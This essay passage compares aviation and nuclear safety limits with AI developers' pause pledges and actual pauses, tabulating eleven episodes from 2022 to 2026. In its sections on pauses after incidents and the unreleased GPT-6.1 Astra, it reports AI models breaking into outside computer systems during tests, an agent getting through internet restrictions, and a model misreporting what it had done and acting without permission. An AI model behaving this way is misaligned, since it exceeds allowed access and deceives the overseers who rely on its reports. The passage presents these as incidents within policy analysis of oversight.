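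When LaMia flight 2933 crashed in November 2016, the danger was already in the flight plan. The small jet was carrying a Brazilian football team from Bolivia to Medellín, Colombia. The plan gave a flight time of four hours and 22 minutes, and the aircraft had only enough fuel for that time, with no reserve and none for reaching an alternate airport. It ran out of fuel close to Medellín's airport, and 71 of the 77 people on board died.

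Colombian investigators found that the crew knew their fuel was low and had discussed stopping to refuel. The crew asked for priority only in the last minutes, when another aircraft with a possible fuel leak was already ahead of them. The captain was a part-owner of the airline. An early emergency call would have cost money and drawn attention to an illegal flight plan, so he had more reason than most captains to keep quiet.

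Both crews failed to declare an emergency in time, even though their own lives were at risk. AI executives would usually be much further from the harm their systems might cause. If personal danger does not always produce an honest declaration, a rule for AI should not rely on the good sense of the person in charge. In LaMia's case, a check that could have kept the aircraft on the ground would have helped more than any in-flight procedure.

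### Fuel that meets the legal minimum

Ryanair's fuel policy had drawn criticism long before the flight from Pisa. In May 2010, one of its aircraft failed to land at Alicante, diverted to Valencia and declared a fuel emergency. Spain's civil aviation accident commission concluded that the airline's fuel-saving policy met the legal minimum but tended to leave no extra fuel for unexpected problems.

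The argument resumed in July 2012, when storms at Madrid diverted three Ryanair flights to Valencia, where all three declared fuel emergencies. Ryanair replied that its aircraft carried the required fuel, that its captains could take more, and that the crews had followed procedure by declaring emergencies. The Irish Aviation Authority, which regulates the airline, found that all three flights had left with more fuel than their flight plans required. It also advised Ryanair to review its fuel policy and consider giving crews more guidance on fuel for busy airports in bad weather.

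The Spanish criticism and the Irish findings are compatible. An airline can obey the reserve rule on every flight and still reach the trigger more often than one that carries more fuel. If captains feel pressure to take little extra, they give up more of the margin before take-off, and safety depends more on the in-flight rule. But the crew of the flight from Pisa had loaded plenty of extra fuel, and Ottopagine's *Ryanair da Pisa atterrò con 363 chili di carburante* reports that the investigators did not blame the incident on a simple pilot error. That flight is therefore poor evidence that Ryanair's cost-saving caused the danger.

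Comparing airlines would be more informative. The Spanish criticism would have much stronger support if Ryanair's captains declared fuel emergencies more often per 100,000 landings than captains at other airlines flying to the same airports in the same weather. A raw count would mislead, because a large airline has more emergencies by flying more.

### A reactor that ran past the proposed date

Commercial pressure is easier to trace at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks in metal tubes on top of similar reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. That would have required Davis-Besse to shut down. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the spring.

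NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December 2001. After discussions with the company, the agency dropped the order and accepted a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had corroded a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant.

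The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision. The report also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would order a shutdown, instead of requiring the owner to give reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The agency's chairman rejected the criticism as unfair to staff who had weighed the safety evidence. The dispute over motives is hard to settle from outside, but the shift in the burden of proof matters whatever the motive, because a shortage of evidence then favours whoever wants to continue.

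The cavity had been growing for years before the delay, but the delay kept the reactor running for several more weeks with damage that nobody at the NRC knew about. The agency was worried about cracked tubes, and the shutdown revealed a different, more serious problem. Stopping an AI training run could have a similar benefit if it gave testers time to examine the model for dangers that the trigger does not measure.

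The company's information was also unreliable. In a 2006 settlement worth $28 million, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the reactor's condition. The NRC had separately fined it $5.45 million. The plant stayed closed for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million, roughly 18 times the settlement and fine combined. A farsighted owner would have inspected early, but in the autumn of 2001 the cost of a shutdown was certain and the much larger loss was only a possibility.

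Davis-Besse also shows why it matters what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the reactor rules described earlier, a plant that exceeds a safety limit must shut down without waiting for an order. Here the NRC had only a suspicion, so the reactor would keep running unless officials acted. Most proposals for AI would put the regulator in the same position whenever a test result was ambiguous, unless the rule required the developer to pause until it had resolved the doubt.

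### What pilots told researchers

Surveys can reach pilots whose flights never appear in an accident report. In *Atypical Employment in Aviation* (2015), Yves Jorens and colleagues at Ghent University surveyed more than 6,600 European pilots, mainly about their contracts. More than one in six had no direct, permanent job with the airline they flew for, and instead had arrangements such as agency work or self-employment. About seven in ten of the self-employed pilots flew for low-cost airlines.

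The Ghent survey also asked whether pilots could change an airline's instructions on grounds such as flight safety. Pilots on insecure contracts were more likely to doubt that they could. Captains have the same legal authority over the fuel load under every contract, but a pilot whom the airline pays by the flight and can drop without notice has more to lose by using that authority or refusing to take off.

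*European Pilots' Perceptions of Safety Culture in European Aviation* (2016), by Tom Reader and colleagues at the London School of Economics, reports a survey of 7,239 pilots. Fifty-one percent thought their airline did not take fatigue seriously, 28 percent said it had too few staff to work safely, and fewer than 20 percent felt it cared about their wellbeing. Yet more than 90 percent thought their colleagues were committed to safety. Pilots at low-cost and cargo airlines, and those on insecure contracts, tended to view safety at their airline less favourably.

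These answers suggest that pilots trust each other more than they trust management. They are weaker evidence about fuel, because a pilot who thinks an airline ignores fatigue may still load as much fuel as seems wise and declare an emergency without hesitation. To learn about reserve limits, researchers would need to ask how often pilots wanted more fuel but didn't take it, or put off a declaration, and then compare the answers with flight data.

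A large sample does not correct for who chose to reply. With 7,239 answers, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, but pilots with complaints may have been keener to take part. If pilots who thought their airline neglected fatigue were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the survey's 51 percent would correspond to only 26 percent of all pilots. The bias could also run the other way if pilots on insecure contracts feared that their employer might identify them.

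### Why the reports overstate failure

Accident reports have a stronger bias, because investigators mostly study flights that went wrong. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 captains reach the fuel trigger in a year, and 990 declare promptly while ten delay. If 1 percent of the captains who declare promptly and half of those who delay have a serious incident, investigators will write about 15 reports. About a third of those reports will describe a captain who delayed, although only 1 percent of captains did.

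The outcome also affects how people judge a decision. If the jet from Pisa had landed at Edinburgh, few people would have heard that Manchester had refused it, but the refusal would have been just as mistaken. Many similar mistakes probably go unrecorded because the next approach succeeds. The reports can therefore overstate how often captains fail to declare and understate how often airports mishandle their requests.

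For these reasons, the cases are better evidence of how a limit can fail than of how often it does. Avianca 52 shows that an indirect request for help can go unrecognised, and Davis-Besse shows that a regulator may accept a delay that suits the owner. Estimating how common either problem is would also require data on uneventful cases.

Airliners already log the fuel on board throughout each flight. Combined with radio recordings, those logs could show how many flights came close to the final reserve, how early each captain spoke up, and how quickly controllers responded. An AI rule could likewise require developers from the start to keep and report every test result near a trigger, even when nothing happened afterward.

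## What AI developers did when a limit came near

AI developers have worked under limits they set themselves since September 2023, but no automatic record shows how close they came to those limits. The available evidence consists of company announcements, policy documents, a share prospectus and press reports. These describe about ten times when a developer held something back, and most of the details come from the developer itself.

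The earliest case began before any of these policies existed. Anthropic had an early version of its first model, Claude 1, in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until March 2023. No written rule required the delay. Amodei says the company feared starting an arms race, according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*. Once OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, he considered the race under way and saw no more reason to wait. He thinks the delay gave the world a few more months and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

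### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The sixfold margin and the tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, described earlier, were meant to give it time to act.

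Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need. Its pledge was therefore vaguest for the models that would be hardest to protect and most likely to force a pause.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This threshold mainly concerns the risk that a model could help people with modest resources and expertise obtain chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

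This is the best example of an AI developer obeying its own trigger. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which treated it as a reason to let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running. But Anthropic did not have to stop anything, and it describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable (Anthropic, 2026), so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if obeying required a large sacrifice.

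Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

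Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic said it had hoped its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but ambiguous test results made a weak case to outsiders. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for its higher levels on its own. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

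Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The document concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the pledge before ever having to act on it.

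Anthropic officials were blunter in the press. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, a statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to the standard example of pre-commitment, the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

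In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes two lists of safeguards: those it plans to adopt whatever others do, and stronger ones it thinks the whole industry needs but will not promise to adopt alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself against but does not treat as binding, and a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This improves on rules that apply only at release, although it leads only to disclosure and does not require the company to stop.

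Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees never described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting one. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had existed.

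Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it removed it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post does not claim a causal link between the growth and the removal, but the growth shows how much more the company stood to lose from a pause.

Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force, as discussed under the objection to stopping alone. But it applied just as well in 2023, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not yet adopted similar policies, and Anthropic made the pledge anyway. By 2026, governments had still not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped, and it had far more to lose by pausing. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that a promise will weaken in this way unless someone else can enforce it.

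Anthropic still promises to try to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. If it has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until the lead runs out. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, quotes this clause and applies it to a hypothetical company with a two-month lead, which could resume work after two months even if it had fixed nothing.

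Anthropic has also kept revising its policy. The policy page lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which all took effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Including these, the policy went through eight versions in 32 months, four of them within a three-month period.

One numerical threshold in version 3.0 applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The two measures have different baselines, so the estimate does not show that a model had crossed the threshold, but a range that extends well below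 and well above two leaves the question open. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to closer monitoring, ambitious security projects and an externally reviewed risk report, but not to a pause.

### OpenAI's Critical level

On paper, OpenAI's framework had a stricter stopping rule. Both the 2023 version and the 2025 text that Stelling and colleagues scored required the company to halt development at the critical level.

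In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities.

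Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have released Astra only after safeguards lowered its rating two levels, from critical to medium. The company's actions look more like Karnofsky's if-then commitment, in which work waits until suitable protections are in place. This is a reasonable way to apply a limit, because the danger depends on what people can get the model to do. But it is much weaker than a halt, because OpenAI decides both whether the model is dangerous and whether the protections are good enough.

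The level had some effect. OpenAI acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof and declared the result publicly. But a release began within four weeks of the first warning, which would have surprised anyone who took "critical" to mean the point where development stops.

### Pauses after incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, in which the models were not supposed to reach outside systems.

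After its own incident, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

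In September OpenAI paused again after an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted much of their other work with tools. It said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

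These stops were quick and apparently broad. They are good evidence that a developer can halt training when it wants to, which weakens any claim that stopping is technically impractical. But the companies acted only after something had gone wrong, and a limit set in advance is supposed to take effect before that.

Later that month OpenAI published guidelines for the evidence it wants before training a new model. The goal is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve, and staff would record their dissent in advance by describing how the project might fail. thezvi welcomes the plan but notes that OpenAI calls such safety cases an aspiration, and would like the board to have a veto too. The guidelines answer one of the questions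 that Stelling and colleagues raised, about who could order a stop, though all three approvers work for the company that wants to train the model.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The tests compared the model with its predecessor, not with a level OpenAI had set in advance.

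The cancellation deprived OpenAI of an upgrade, but probably not of a whole generation of models. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later versions from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the decision was a normal part of business because the model would not have been good for users.

If he is right, the case is weaker evidence about safety limits than it first seems. Few customers would pay for an agent that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model. The decision would be stronger evidence if customers had wanted the model.

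Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new models in its two strongest classes, Opus and Mythos, until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic had not promised to do this, and it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Companies that want to coordinate such restraint also have to worry about competition law. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that Amodei's September plan therefore asked for a legal waiver for voluntary cooperation between developers.

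### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei says Anthropic withheld Mythos, a strong model, for safety reasons from February to June earlier in the year, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. He wrote that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

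On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some new advanced models, and that Amodei described the setbacks as "costly delays".

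Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 staff, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to the dozens of technical staff it had already moved. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. A hundred people are about 2 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees, but probably a larger share of those who could train a frontier model.

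Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, and Amodei's essay added alignment as a second. The prospectus also listed the delay among the risks to the business, because safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and cost it revenue.

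Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, will see the day training starts, or can check whether the safety work is finished. A move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from less than five weeks (30 November to 1 January) to 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January). The blog accepts that something probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a useful outside pressure, similar to Dean and Larsen's plan to put compute figures in financial disclosures, but it mainly protects investors and does not make Anthropic keep to any date.

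Six weeks is a fairly large part of the lead Anthropic might have. Amodei says only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models trailed closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The delay uses up about a third of a four-month lead, or about an eighth of a 12-month lead.

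Competitors kept developing and selling models during the delay. By late October, the Chinese company Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was in its evaluation period. The delayed model could not have earned anything for some time, and Anthropic kept releasing other products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

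### What six weeks might cost

Anthropic has not published what a six-week delay to its next model would cost, but the figure can be roughly estimated from its accounts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 20 percent, an invented figure, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion. The company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could easily afford this.

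The six-week delay does not show that Anthropic would accept a six-month one. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing new for six months, all its models would be older than that, and models of that age had brought in less than a fifth of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not it uses them.

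Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion at a market value of about $1.3 trillion. The essay may have had little to do with this, because index funds had to buy the shares at the close of trading that day. Investors might also react much worse to an open-ended halt than to a short, voluntary delay. One guess, in the LessWrong post, is that a halt forced by alarming test results might cost Anthropic $2 billion in value a day.

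A stop can also bring benefits. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is true, a delay helps recruitment and puts pressure on rivals, so its net cost is smaller than the lost revenue.

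### Fourteen days before a new model helps build the next

Amodei announced a standing rule on the same day. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company may still use it for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

Anthropic's two-week wait before its researchers use a new model is the most precise limit that any developer had adopted for recursive self-improvement, because the length is fixed and the required action is clear. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so Anthropic loses only two weeks of the new model's advantage. That advantage will grow if each new model speeds up research by more than the last, and so will the temptation to shorten the wait.

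The exemption is the weak point because Anthropic decides for itself what qualifies as safety work, whereas Dean and Larsen would count work that improves both safety and capabilities towards their cap. Testing how well the new model follows instructions, for example, could be safety work or preparation for a better product. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, and he writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Tech Trenches points out that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log.

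### The episodes compared

The table classifies each episode by its cause and by who could end it. Some of OpenAI's August pauses overlapped, and a few entries are uncertain. The only evidence for Google is a one-line mention in the newsletter *AI Roundup 147* that Gemini 3 Deep Think was released after delays for safety evaluations.

| Episode | What stopped | Cause | Length | Who decided the restart | Reported cost |
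|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, 2022–23 | Release | Judgement | Until March 2023 | Anthropic, after a rival's launch | Probably the lead in consumer AI |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing; stricter safeguards added | Pre-set trigger, as a precaution | None | Not applicable | "Reasonable" |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | Release | Safety evaluations | Unknown | Google | Unknown |
| Mythos, 2026 | General release | Judgement | Four months | Anthropic | Much of a lead of several months |
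| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some internal work | Pre-set level possibly reached | Unknown; release began within four weeks | OpenAI | Unknown |
| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning before release | Incident | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Anthropic testing, summer 2026 | Some cybersecurity tests and reinforcement learning | Incident | Several weeks | Anthropic | Unknown |
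| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Training and tool use of the most capable models | Incident | Open-ended | OpenAI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Judgement after tests | Permanent for this version | No restart | A planned upgrade |
| Anthropic's newest models, late 2026 | General release | Judgement | Until safeguards improve | Anthropic | "Costly delays" |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | Judgement | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Later revenue; part of its lead |

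Limits set in advance caused only two of the 11 episodes, and in one of those nothing stopped. Incidents caused three, and most of the rest came from someone's judgement at the time. So far, written limits have played a smaller part in actual stops than their prominence in company policies suggests.

### Do developers stop at a cost?

The table gives some support to the view that developers will stop even when stopping hurts them. Anthropic gave up part of its lead with Mythos, and OpenAI interrupted training during a close race. At least some of this was more than publicity, particularly since Anthropic had to warn investors about the same delay it later presented as leadership.

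But the companies supplied nearly all the cost estimates, and they have reason to exaggerate them. They may also call something a sacrifice when they would have done it anyway. In September 2026, for instance, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year.

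The other reading is that developers stop only on terms they can revise. Everything in the table fits this. In every case where work resumed, the developer decided when, and Anthropic removed its one firm promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's prospectus also supports this reading. Mowshowitz interprets it as telling investors that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators, and that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research. Anthropic also acknowledges in its safety policy that work on reducing risks can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

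This reading also has a weakness, because no developer has yet faced a stop it could not revise. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards, and OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules. Keeping control when nobody else can take it does not show that a company would defy a regulator. The company may sincerely prefer a law that also binds its rivals, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do.

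The record supports a combination of the two readings. Developers have accepted delays of weeks or months that their businesses could withstand and that they could end. Nobody has seen one accept a delay that threatened its business. An extension of Anthropic's pretraining delay beyond January would be better evidence than the original six weeks, especially if a rival had just released a stronger model and Anthropic named the safety work that was still unfinished.

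### Stops that did not happen

The table can include only stops that somebody announced or reported. If a developer reached a dangerous level and carried on, there may be nothing to record. For example, if developers had reached such a level 20 times, stopped ten times and announced only the stops, outsiders would see ten successes and no failures, even though developers had stopped only half the time.

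The incidents at Google and Anthropic in 2026 would not have appeared in either company's record if journalists and staff had not investigated. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

In 2024 Anthropic put off Claude Opus 3.5 without giving a new date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described months of pretraining, fine-tuning and safety tests but did not name a safety limit as the cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether to count this as a safety delay.

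Evaluators with access to a company could keep a dated list of every test result near a threshold and what managers did next. METR's work at Anthropic was a first step, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Knowing how often a developer should have stopped would require such evidence, and for now the developer decides who sees it.
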